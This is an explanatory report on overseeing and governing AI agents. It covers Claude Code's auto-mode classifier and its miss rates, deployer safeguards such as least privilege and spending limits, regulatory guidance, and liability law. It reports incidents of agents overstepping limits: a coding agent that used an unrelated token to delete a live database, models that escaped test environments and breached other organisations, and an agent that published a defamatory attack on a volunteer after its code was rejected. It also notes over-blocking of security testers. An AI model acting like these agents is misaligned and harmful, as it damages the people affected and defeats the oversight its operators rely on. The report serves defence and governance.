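Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having software do most of the approving. In auto mode, a classifier checks actions that could do damage before the agent takes them. It lets safe ones through and blocks the rest. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps too.

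Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files the agent has read, so instructions planted in them can't influence it directly.

| Test of auto mode | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions by mistake |
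| 52 real cases of an agent going too far | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Missed 11% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7% |

The first three results are from an early version and the last two from August. The 17% matters most for everyday use because it is based on real agent actions, but with only 52 cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much less favourable outside test, in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions in deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

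In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode did far better than the human testers at catching dangerous commands. It blocked 937 of the 1,053, and the testers rejected only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, with 110 commands still missed.

Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own settings, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

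The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The testers did poorly, but someone who checks one important change, knowing what could go wrong, may do much better than someone answering their fiftieth routine request, though the experiment didn't test this.

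### Are users the right people to supervise agents?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers, deployers and users should share the work of supervising agents, but that almost all of it now falls on users, who lack the means to do it well. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the agent's actions as an expert would, and the agent produces plans and results faster than anyone can read them. The paper connects this to an older finding that the more an automated system does by itself, the less practiced its operator is when it fails.

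Willison raised a similar objection in October 2025, when OpenAI launched its agent in the Atlas browser. He wrote that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be the user carefully watching the agent at all times.

The companies' terms make the imbalance clearer. Anthropic holds users responsible even for scheduled tasks that run while they are away, and Google does the same for its agent's mistakes and unexpected purchases. Yet a bakery owner can't be expected to know what a shell command will do, when even professional testers approved dangerous ones. Unlike her, the developer can test the agent on thousands of attacks and change how it works.

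The best reply is that only the user knows what they intended. An order for 5,000 boxes might be a mistake, or the owner might have a contract for a wedding fair. Auto mode's errors support this reply. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't necessarily give permission to overwrite a project's shared history. More training data about dangerous commands would not help the classifier determine what that user meant.

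But the owner can know what she wants without being able to judge whether a particular command will achieve it. Developers can reduce this problem by having the agent ask her about results instead of technical steps. She can easily answer "Order 5,000 boxes, with no refunds?" Mitchell and colleagues similarly want developers to interrupt users at a few well-chosen points. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Some of the rejected plans were surely turned down over taste and not safety, but the rejections suggest that people read plans.

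Approving a plan is not enough, because the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers assume the agent will follow its plan, and the agents that Jha and colleagues tested often went far beyond their task after a single error. Software can compare each later action with what the user approved, without the fatigue a person may feel after fifty requests. If the bakery's agent can't open the cheapest supplier's order form, for instance, the software could stop it from emailing the supplier's staff at home and ask the owner what to do.

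## What should an organisation do before and while it runs an agent?

A firm that offers an agent to the public can't rely on users to supervise the agent, because some of them may be trying to cheat the firm. The firm has to restrict the agent, and its contract with the developer makes it responsible if the restrictions fail.

### Duties in the contract

Anthropic makes deployers responsible for their agents' actions and sets stricter requirements for advice and decisions that could seriously affect someone in 11 areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge that kind of output, any licence the law requires, and the authority to change the recommendation. The reviewer remains responsible for it. The deployer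 must also tell the person affected that AI produced the recommendation, but need not name the model.

Suppose the box wholesaler builds a customer-service agent on Claude. These requirements don't apply when the agent answers questions about deliveries. But if it also decided how much trade credit to give the bakery owner, a qualified employee would probably have to review each decision, including any decision to lower her limit. The wholesaler could avoid the review by having the agent apply a fixed formula, because Anthropic exempts cases where the model exercises no judgment about the individual.

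Hazardous equipment has its own rules. If an agent ran a conveyor belt that could injure someone, and no person approved each command, a qualified person would have to be able to watch the belt and stop it at any time. The belt would have to stop or stay in a safe state if it lost its connection to Anthropic, and its speed limit would have to be built into the machine or a separate controller so the model could not override it.

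OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and its list of those areas is similar but open-ended. A saved copy of OpenAI's policy shows that the October 2025 version covered only high-stakes "decisions". The current rule also covers transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or other important interests.

The new wording matters for agents, which often carry out decisions people have made. If a landlord decides to evict a tenant and has an agent file the court papers, the agent takes a serious step but doesn't make the decision. Anthropic's review requirement does not apply when the model only carries out a decision a person has already made. OpenAI's rule seems to require review, although OpenAI doesn't explain whether the landlord's earlier decision would count.

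Anthropic is more specific about the review, which it requires to be meaningful. OpenAI's rule doesn't specify who the reviewer must be, what they must check or whether the person affected must know about the AI. (A separate rule requires a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives tailored advice that legally requires a licence.) A clerk who approved 300 decisions an hour might satisfy OpenAI's wording but could hardly satisfy Anthropic's.

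Neither company clearly requires human review for an ordinary refund. Anthropic waives it for a few decisions that are wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim in full. Its review rules are meant to protect the person affected, and a dishonest customer could exploit an agent that pays without review. The wholesaler therefore needs its own controls.

### Protecting a refund agent

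Suppose the wholesaler's agent can read order records, open couriers' tracking pages in a browser, run code to check invoices, and issue refunds. A dishonest customer might claim a refund for boxes that arrived intact, ask for another customer's address, or use the agent's browser to harass a competitor. A dishonest employee might refund a friend or look up where a former partner lives.

| Measure | Customer misuse it stops or limits | Employee misuse it stops or limits |
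|---|---|---|
| Fewest permissions that suffice | Seeing other customers' records; sending a refund to a new card | Using the agent for work outside the employee's role |
| Separate account for the agent | Little direct effect | Passing off a personal refund as the agent's |
| Isolated code execution | Running scripts against other people's websites | Copying the customer list with a script |
| Spending and rate limits | Many small false claims | Large or repeated refunds to a friend |
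| Logs that name a person | Repeated claims under one login | Looking up customers without a work reason |
| A tested way to stop the agent | Any misuse still under way | Any misuse still under way |
| A way to report abuse | Harm to outsiders that the firm can't see | Misuse that a colleague or customer notices |
| Well-guarded keys | Use of a leaked key | Private use of the firm's key, including after leaving |

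*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, is the most detailed official advice on such measures. Its central recommendation is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. The wholesaler's agent needs the orders of the customer it is serving, so ordinary software should select those records based on the customer's login. A customer then can't get the model to reveal someone else's address, because the model doesn't have it. The browser can likewise be limited to couriers' sites, though the wholesaler would have to update the list whenever it changes courier.

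Even a restricted agent can be misused if it has more rights than the person using it. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and also "clean up" the firewall logs, and it does both because its own permissions allow it. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. To prevent it, the wholesaler's software has to check the rights of both the agent and the person asking. It should do this at every request, since an employee may have changed jobs since the agent started running.

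The agent also needs its own account. If it issued refunds through a manager's login, the manager could be blamed for the agent's mistakes, or could give a friend a refund and blame the agent. But a separate account identifies only the agent, not the person who made the request. In another of the agencies' examples, an attacker misuses a procurement agent, and the logs look legitimate because every action was carried out under the agent's trusted identity. Each log entry should therefore record who made the request, what they asked for, what the agent read and what it did.

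The agencies advise preventing agents from writing to their logs and having a person approve any request to delete log records. A deployer whose developer keeps no data especially needs its own logs, because nobody else may have any after an incident. The agencies also warn that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find. The wholesaler could keep a short record of every refund for years and delete full transcripts after a few months, which would also better protect its customers' privacy.

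Isolated code execution means running the agent's code where it can't reach anything it doesn't need. Code that compares two invoices, for example, needs only those invoices, not the internet or the customer database. A customer who persuades the agent to run a hostile script, or an employee who wants to copy the customer list, can do very little with code isolated this way.

Spending limits work even when someone has deceived the agent. Suppose the payment system lets the agent refund up to $40 per order. A customer with ten orders could still claim $400, so the wholesaler adds a limit of $80 per customer per month. Someone with 50 accounts could still take $4,000 in a month. A limit of $600 a day across all customers would spread that over about a week, which gives the staff time to notice.

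The daily limit can also hurt honest customers, since a thief might use it up early in the day. Requests above any limit should therefore go to an employee rather than be refused. The agencies advise that the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the payment system enforces that decision, a customer can't get around it by persuading the model.

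To stop the agent in an emergency, the wholesaler should block its account in the payment system instead of telling it to stop. This works even if the agent misunderstands instructions or has started helper agents, as long as they use the same account. Staff should test the block before launch and time how long it takes. The test may uncover a scheduled task with a login that everyone forgot. Staff should also practise handling refunds by hand, because a manager with no other way to serve customers may hesitate to switch the agent off.

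Some harm is visible only to outsiders, such as the people who run a website that the agent bombards with requests. The wholesaler needs to publish a contact for complaints, and whoever reads the complaints must be able to find the matching log entry. It helps if people know they are dealing with an agent. Anthropic requires customer-facing agents to disclose that they are AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the product's interface.

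Thieves collect API keys that companies expose by accident, so the wholesaler should protect its key as carefully as its password for the payment system. Each product should have its own key, so the wholesaler can cancel one key without shutting down its other products. The agencies prefer credentials that expire when a job ends, because these are much less useful to a thief or a former employee.

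None of these measures stops a customer who lies about one crushed delivery and stays within the limits. Such a customer would often fool a human clerk too, and the wholesaler may decide that asking everyone for photographs costs more than the fraud. A manager who can change the limits is a more serious problem. The best protection is probably to require a second person to approve any change.

### Where the official guidance differs

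Singapore, the United States and a group of national cyber agencies have worked on guidance for organisations that run agents. None of this guidance by itself legally binds a private firm.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) on 22 January. The current version, 1.5, appeared on 20 May and was revised on 5 June. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the May update added case studies and new practices on matters such as systems of several agents, third-party agents, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

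CISA (2026), the American civilian cyber security agency, published the joint advice on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies describe it as general material and not legal advice.

NIST, the US standards body, has several projects on agents under way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft that proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST took comments on it until 2 April. NIST also launched a wider programme for agent standards in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

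A third project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, would adapt NIST's main catalogue of security controls to AI. It was called "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" until October, when NIST renamed it because a presidential order told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The project's page lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed topics, but the only draft controls it offers are an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. So a deployer can't yet use it as a checklist for agents.

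Singapore's IMDA and the cyber agencies disagree mainly about which tasks to give an agent. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, at least until security practices and standards mature. IMDA accepts riskier uses if the organisation limits what the agent can do and has people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. Anthropic's policy also allows high-risk uses with qualified review.

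The agencies' advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks, if taken strictly, might rule out the wholesaler's agent, which moves money and reads customers' addresses. But the agencies also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which an agent kept to low-risk tasks would not take, so their advice isn't entirely consistent.

Their caution makes more sense for the power companies and defence bodies among their readers than for a firm that could lose $600 a day. IMDA's approach suits the wholesaler better. IMDA asks organisations to consider how many things an agent can do, how independently it acts and whether its actions can be reversed. On these criteria, the addresses need stronger protection than the refunds, because the wholesaler may be able to recover a mistaken payment but can't take back an address once a stalker has it.

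IMDA and the agencies also differ on how closely people should oversee agents. The agencies want operators to monitor everything an agent does in real time, including its internal processes, and to have people who can interrupt it. In the first version of its framework, IMDA called continuous human oversight of all agents' work "impractical at scale". It recommended human approval at important points and regular audits to check that this approval still works.

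Much of this difference disappears if software does the continuous monitoring, as the agencies also suggest. But IMDA's point about audits is important because the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved so many dangerous commands. The wholesaler could occasionally add a fake, obviously fraudulent refund to the queue and see whether the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers miss half of the fakes, the approval step protects the wholesaler much less than it seems to.

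### Can deployers know enough to comply?

A deployer is responsible for an agent whose model it did not train and usually can't inspect, so it depends heavily on what the developer publishes. For ChatGPT agent as of around late 2025, the AI Agent Index lists a detailed system card, a record of actions that users could see, and a way to pause or stop the agent at any time. The index does not establish which outside standards the product met, and it identifies no rules on web conduct specific to the product.

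The published tests were less helpful for a firm like the wholesaler. OpenAI had tested for policy violations and prompt injection, but on internal data, so a deployer could not check how closely the tests matched its own business. The only outside testing listed in the entry was for biological risks. The researchers also found no incidents, which may mean there were none or that nobody had published them.

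This is one entry about one product, and developers have published more since, including the outside tests of prompt injection that Anthropic paid for. The wholesaler can't learn from general tests, even good ones, how an agent will behave with the wholesaler's own tools and refund manual. Zhang and colleagues found that harmless instructions can make an agent more likely to take forbidden actions, so the wholesaler needs to test the whole system.

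The wholesaler could write several hundred fake refund requests, some dishonest, and run them on a copy of its systems. If the agent handled 299 different dishonest requests without a mistake, that would rule out failure rates above 1%, by the same arithmetic as for OpenAI's manual tests. If the wholesaler then received 200 dishonest requests a month, a 1% failure rate would mean two wrong refunds a month, costing at most $80 under the limits above. The same rate would be much harder to accept if each failure revealed someone's home address. The wholesaler would also have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

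A deployer can often estimate the most harm its agent could do more reliably than how often the agent will misbehave. The maximum harm depends mainly on permissions and limits that the deployer sets, while the frequency of misbehaviour depends on the model and on what people ask it to do. This is a strong reason to spend money on limits before longer instructions to the model.

A deployer that carefully limits its agent still breaches its contract if a new kind of prompt injection makes the agent break Anthropic's policy. A large bank may be able to negotiate for more test results or a fairer division of responsibility, but a box wholesaler probably has to accept the standard terms.

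Deployers may also be unsure of their legal role. In February 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published guidance on agents. It warned that responsibilities become harder to determine when an agent acts autonomously, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). In particular, organisations need to analyse which party is the controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, and which is the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf.

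### What a breach report can teach

On 14 September 2026, the AEPD announced the first report it had received of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. The agent belonged to an attacker outside the breached organisation. According to the announcement, *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque*, the agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in successfully. It then searched the application for flaws by itself, found one, and was able to open invoices and change personal data.

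In its announcement, the authority didn't name the organisation or the model. It also didn't explain how the agent got a working login or how the organisation concluded that an agent was responsible, so other organisations can't tell whether their own defences would have stopped the agent. The authority stressed that the details came from the organisation's own report, which it still had to analyse, and that one case can't establish a trend.

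The authority's advice doesn't depend on those details. Constantin (2026) reports in *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* that the authority wants organisations to cover AI-assisted attacks explicitly in their risk analyses and pay more attention to logins and other credentials. It also wants them to check their response times, because procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow for an agent that tests several systems at once. Vázquez Paredes (2026) adds in *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque ejecutado* that the authority, like Britain's NCSC, sees AI as speeding up and scaling up known methods.

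This advice applies even to organisations that run no agents. Some of the wholesaler's controls would also help against an outside agent that logged in with a customer's stolen password. The payment system would enforce the same refund limits, for example, but those limits would not stop the agent from changing delivery addresses. To limit and repair that damage, the wholesaler would need software that locks an account after an unusual number of changes, and a record of every change so that it could restore the old data. The lock would need to be automatic because an attack that began on a Friday night could otherwise continue all weekend before an employee noticed.

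## Who is legally liable when an agent does harm?

Limits and logs reduce the harm an agent can do but don't always prevent it. If a bakery owner tells her agent to flood a competitor with fake orders, she could face a criminal charge, be sued by the competitor for the cost of cakes nobody collected, and lose her account for breaking the developer's terms.

These consequences have different requirements. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the accused committed the act with a guilty state of mind, usually intent or knowledge. In a civil case, the injured person usually has to show only that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm wrongfully, and carelessness (negligence) is often enough. Breach of contract depends on what the parties promised, so a firm that took every care can still be in breach. A contract ordinarily binds only the people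 who made it, so the competitor can't sue the owner for breaking OpenAI's usage policy.

### Why the agent itself can't be liable

Courts can impose penalties and debts only on legal persons. Companies are legal persons because legislation makes them so, but agents have no such status. An agent also owns nothing that a court could take to pay a victim.

In August 2026, a US federal appeals court described an AI shopping assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

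A legislature could make agents legal persons, as companies are. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy, who warns against this because the companies that profit from AI might escape liability for the harm it does. For example, a fraudster could set up an agent with only $100 in assets and leave victims with no one else to sue.

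### When does intent settle the question?

Liability is clearest when a user orders a crime. The ShinyHunters affiliates who gave an agent a stolen login and told it to retrieve data let it choose the method, but they intended the result. The law treats them much as if they had used ordinary hacking software, and their written instructions may be the best evidence against them.

According to a Reuters report republished by Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the hearing of the shopping case, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" That question doesn't need an answer when the user intended what the agent did, but it becomes difficult when no person did.

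Suppose the bakery owner asks an agent to find out what a competitor charges its biggest customers, and the agent, without being told to, guesses a password to get the price list. A prosecutor would have to show that she knew what the agent would do or, for some offences, that she consciously ignored a serious risk. The case against her would be stronger if the agent had done the same thing last month, or if she had told it never to ask her anything. A civil claim would be easier for the competitor, which might need to show only that a reasonable person would have supervised the agent better.

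Sometimes there is no obvious culprit even when the developer is also the deployer and the user. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of test environments and breached other organisations in the summer of 2026. A developer that runs such a test can't blame a deployer or a user, but a prosecutor may find no one who meant to enter the victim's systems. A civil claim for negligence therefore looks more promising than a prosecution.

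The opposite difficulty is having too many possible defendants. Brinsa describes an incident from April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credentials problem, found a cloud access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor had built the agent, PocketOS had deployed it, and the cloud provider's system had accepted the token. A rental firm that lost bookings would have to work out which of them had been careless, and each could blame the others.

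### Can a company disown its agent?

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight with Air Canada after a grandmother's death when the airline's chatbot suggested applying for a bereavement fare afterwards. Staff later said the airline didn't allow this. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024) records that Moffatt claimed $880.

In February 2024, the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal found for Moffatt against Air Canada. It read the airline's defence as suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). According to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024), the tribunal held that the airline owed the chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. The tribunal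 awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Lawyers cite the case far more often than its size would suggest. Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. It also concerned a company that misinformed its own customer. If a dishonest customer used the wholesaler's agent to harass a stranger, the stranger would need a different argument, probably that the wholesaler should have foreseen the abuse and restricted the agent's browser.

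Later rulings on chatbots have reached similar conclusions. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case in which a clinic's chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors, who managed the company, responsible for the chatbot's claims, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court gave permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. ASIS International reports that on 12 June 2026 another court attributed the contents of an AI search summary to Google and held that a warning to check the answer did not protect the company. Google said it would appeal.

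DLA Piper sees a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, for their website chatbots' statements. Strict liability would go further than Moffatt, where the tribunal found a lack of reasonable care.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers developers, deployers and users. The law was preventive, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with that argument.

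Business groups objected that an earlier version of California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text addresses this by preserving other defences, including evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's share of the fault.

In a misuse case, these remaining defences may matter more than the barred one. Suppose a stalker tricks the wholesaler's agent into revealing a customer's address. The wholesaler can't blame the agent, but it can argue that the trick was unforeseeable and that the stalker deserves most of the blame. The victim still has to prove every other part of the claim. The argument that the trick was unforeseeable may be hard to win. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by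 an agent as foreseeable, and advises companies to document their risk controls.

### Can a user let an agent into a site that objects?

Hinderaker asked about intent at a hearing in Amazon v. Perplexity. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose Assistant can shop for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next, according to the court's opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise such products in its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them.

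Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after Amazon had told it to stop. The judge barred Perplexity's agents from those systems while the case continued, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). An appeals court suspended the order almost immediately.

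On 4 August, a Ninth Circuit panel cancelled the order. It reasoned that Comet's users accessed Amazon themselves, through their own computers and with the Assistant as their tool, so Perplexity probably hadn't "accessed" anything within the meaning of the law. Because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary users to prosecution, the panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour.

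So the court did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's objection. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not consider whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation, or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the statute requires. The court also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort (the law of civil wrongs).

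The ruling may be worse for users than for Perplexity, because if users are the ones who access the site, they are the obvious people to sue. The panel noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Eric Goldman, in comments published with McCarthy's article, thinks this exposes a conflict between sites' need to keep hostile visitors out and the risk that people would incur liability by accident if they had to check every site's rules before visiting.

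The reasoning may not extend to every agent. Comet worked through the user's own computer, whereas OpenAI's dots and many Cowork tasks run on machines in the cloud. ZwillGen notes that the court did not rule out that a developer could control an agent closely enough to count as the one gaining access. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what the provider does, without a clear rule to guide them.

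Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court rejected Amazon's latest bid on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place. The ruling concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon can still pursue the case in the lower court.

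### European rules

The EU's AI Act regulates how organisations use AI, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. Deployers of systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and keep logs for at least six months. The wholesaler's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that sorted the company's job applications would be. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. Regulators can fine a deployer that breaks the rules, but the fine doesn't go to the victim.

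Other laws, including the new Product Liability Directive, govern compensation. According to *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*, EU countries must implement the directive by 9 December 2026, and it treats software and AI as products subject to strict liability if defective. A victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

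The directive compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business. A bakery owner whose agent ordered 5,000 boxes by mistake would get nothing under the directive. A stalking victim with a diagnosed illness might have a claim if a court accepted that an agent was defective because it readily helped the stalker. Courts have yet to consider that argument because the new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December. The rules also exempt free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which could exclude some of the software people use to run agents at home.

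### The agent that attacked a volunteer

In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved that task for beginners. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking the maintainer by name. It later posted an apology.

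The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the operator described a social experiment in which an agent running on OpenClaw would find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to keep a blog and usually answered its questions about comments with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After complaints, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but left it running for six days after the post appeared.

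Nobody can fully check this account. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the post eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it instructions at any time. Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was only pretending to be an agent at 5%. The operator has since deleted the agent's virtual machine, which made its internal records unrecoverable, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*

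If the operator ordered the attack, this is the easy case again. If not, a claim might still succeed. Shambaugh calls the post defamatory, and it contained factual errors. Under American law, a private person suing for defamation must generally show a damaging false statement of fact and at least negligence by the person responsible. Giving an agent a public blog, telling it not to ask before responding to people, and letting it publish this post unreviewed looks careless. The operator's position worsened once the complaints arrived, because the operator then knew about the post and could have taken it down.

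The operator was the person who could most easily have prevented the harm, by reading each post before it went online or by not giving the agent a blog. The operator could also have given it calmer instructions. The agent's "soul" file, a plain-language description of its personality, called it a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. The agent may have written some of those lines itself, since OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it.

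OpenClaw's developers could have changed that invitation. As Shambaugh notes, the default file also tells agents to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking. The developers could have locked the file and made agents wait for approval before publishing anything about a named person. An operator might have switched those protections off, but that would have been a deliberate choice and useful evidence in court. The developers couldn't have stopped this post themselves, because they weren't running the agent.

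A model developer could have trained its model to refuse. Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an attack if asked through their websites. But the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. A classifier might have caught the post if a hosted model wrote it, but not if the operator ran an open-weight model on their own hardware.

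Any claim is harder to bring when the operator is anonymous. A victim can ask a court to order a website or hosting company to disclose who is behind an account, but that costs money and may lead only to a false name. Shambaugh wants rules that let people trace an agent to its owner, and wants platforms to enforce them.

### Who should pay?

A 2023 OpenAI paper on governing agentic systems argued that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every direct harm an agent causes that would otherwise go uncompensated. This principle would give victims someone to sue, but it doesn't settle which party should pay.

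Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it as a company answers for human staff who sign contracts in its name. The deployer chooses the agent's tasks and permissions and benefits from its work, and a victim can usually find out who deployed it. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, as reported by PYMNTS, courts are likely to ask whether the deployer authorised the conduct.

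But control is often divided. An employer can interview and retrain an employee, while the wholesaler can't inspect the model, and the developer may replace it with a new version. In a case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool had acted as the employers' agent. A tool's supplier can therefore face a claim as well as the company that uses it.

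Another approach assigns liability to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in the 1970s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people run agents at home and that the agents' unreviewed posts cause $80,000 of harm a year. Each operator could prevent their share by spending $10 worth of time on checking, but the total would be $100,000, which is more than the harm. Suppose also that the software's developers could prevent the same harm with an approval setting that costs $20,000 a year to build and maintain. Under this approach, the developers should be liable if they don't provide the setting, rather than the operators.

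A court would need to know what each party's precautions would cost, and these costs change as the technology does. In cases of deliberate misuse, the user could prevent the harm most cheaply by not committing the crime. But a victim who can't find the user can't recover damages from them, so the court has to look for the next cheapest precaution, and the developer, deployer and website may each argue that another party should have taken it.

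Strict liability for developers would avoid much of that argument. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate test if reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties. Suppose reasonable precautions reduce the yearly harm from one model from $1 million to $200,000, and any further reduction would cost more than it saved. A developer that took those precautions would owe nothing under negligence, and the victims would bear the remaining $200,000. Under strict liability, the developer would pay that amount and could spread the cost across its customers. It would also have a reason to look for precautions that courts don't yet expect.

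For misuse, however, strict liability would make developers pay for crimes that their customers chose to commit. Developers might find it safest to refuse all dual-use work, which would hurt the security testers whom classifiers already block too often. A large company could absorb the cost, but a small developer of open-weight models might stop publishing them, since it can't monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. Limiting strict liability to defects, as the EU directive does, reduces this problem but brings back the argument over what counts as a defect.

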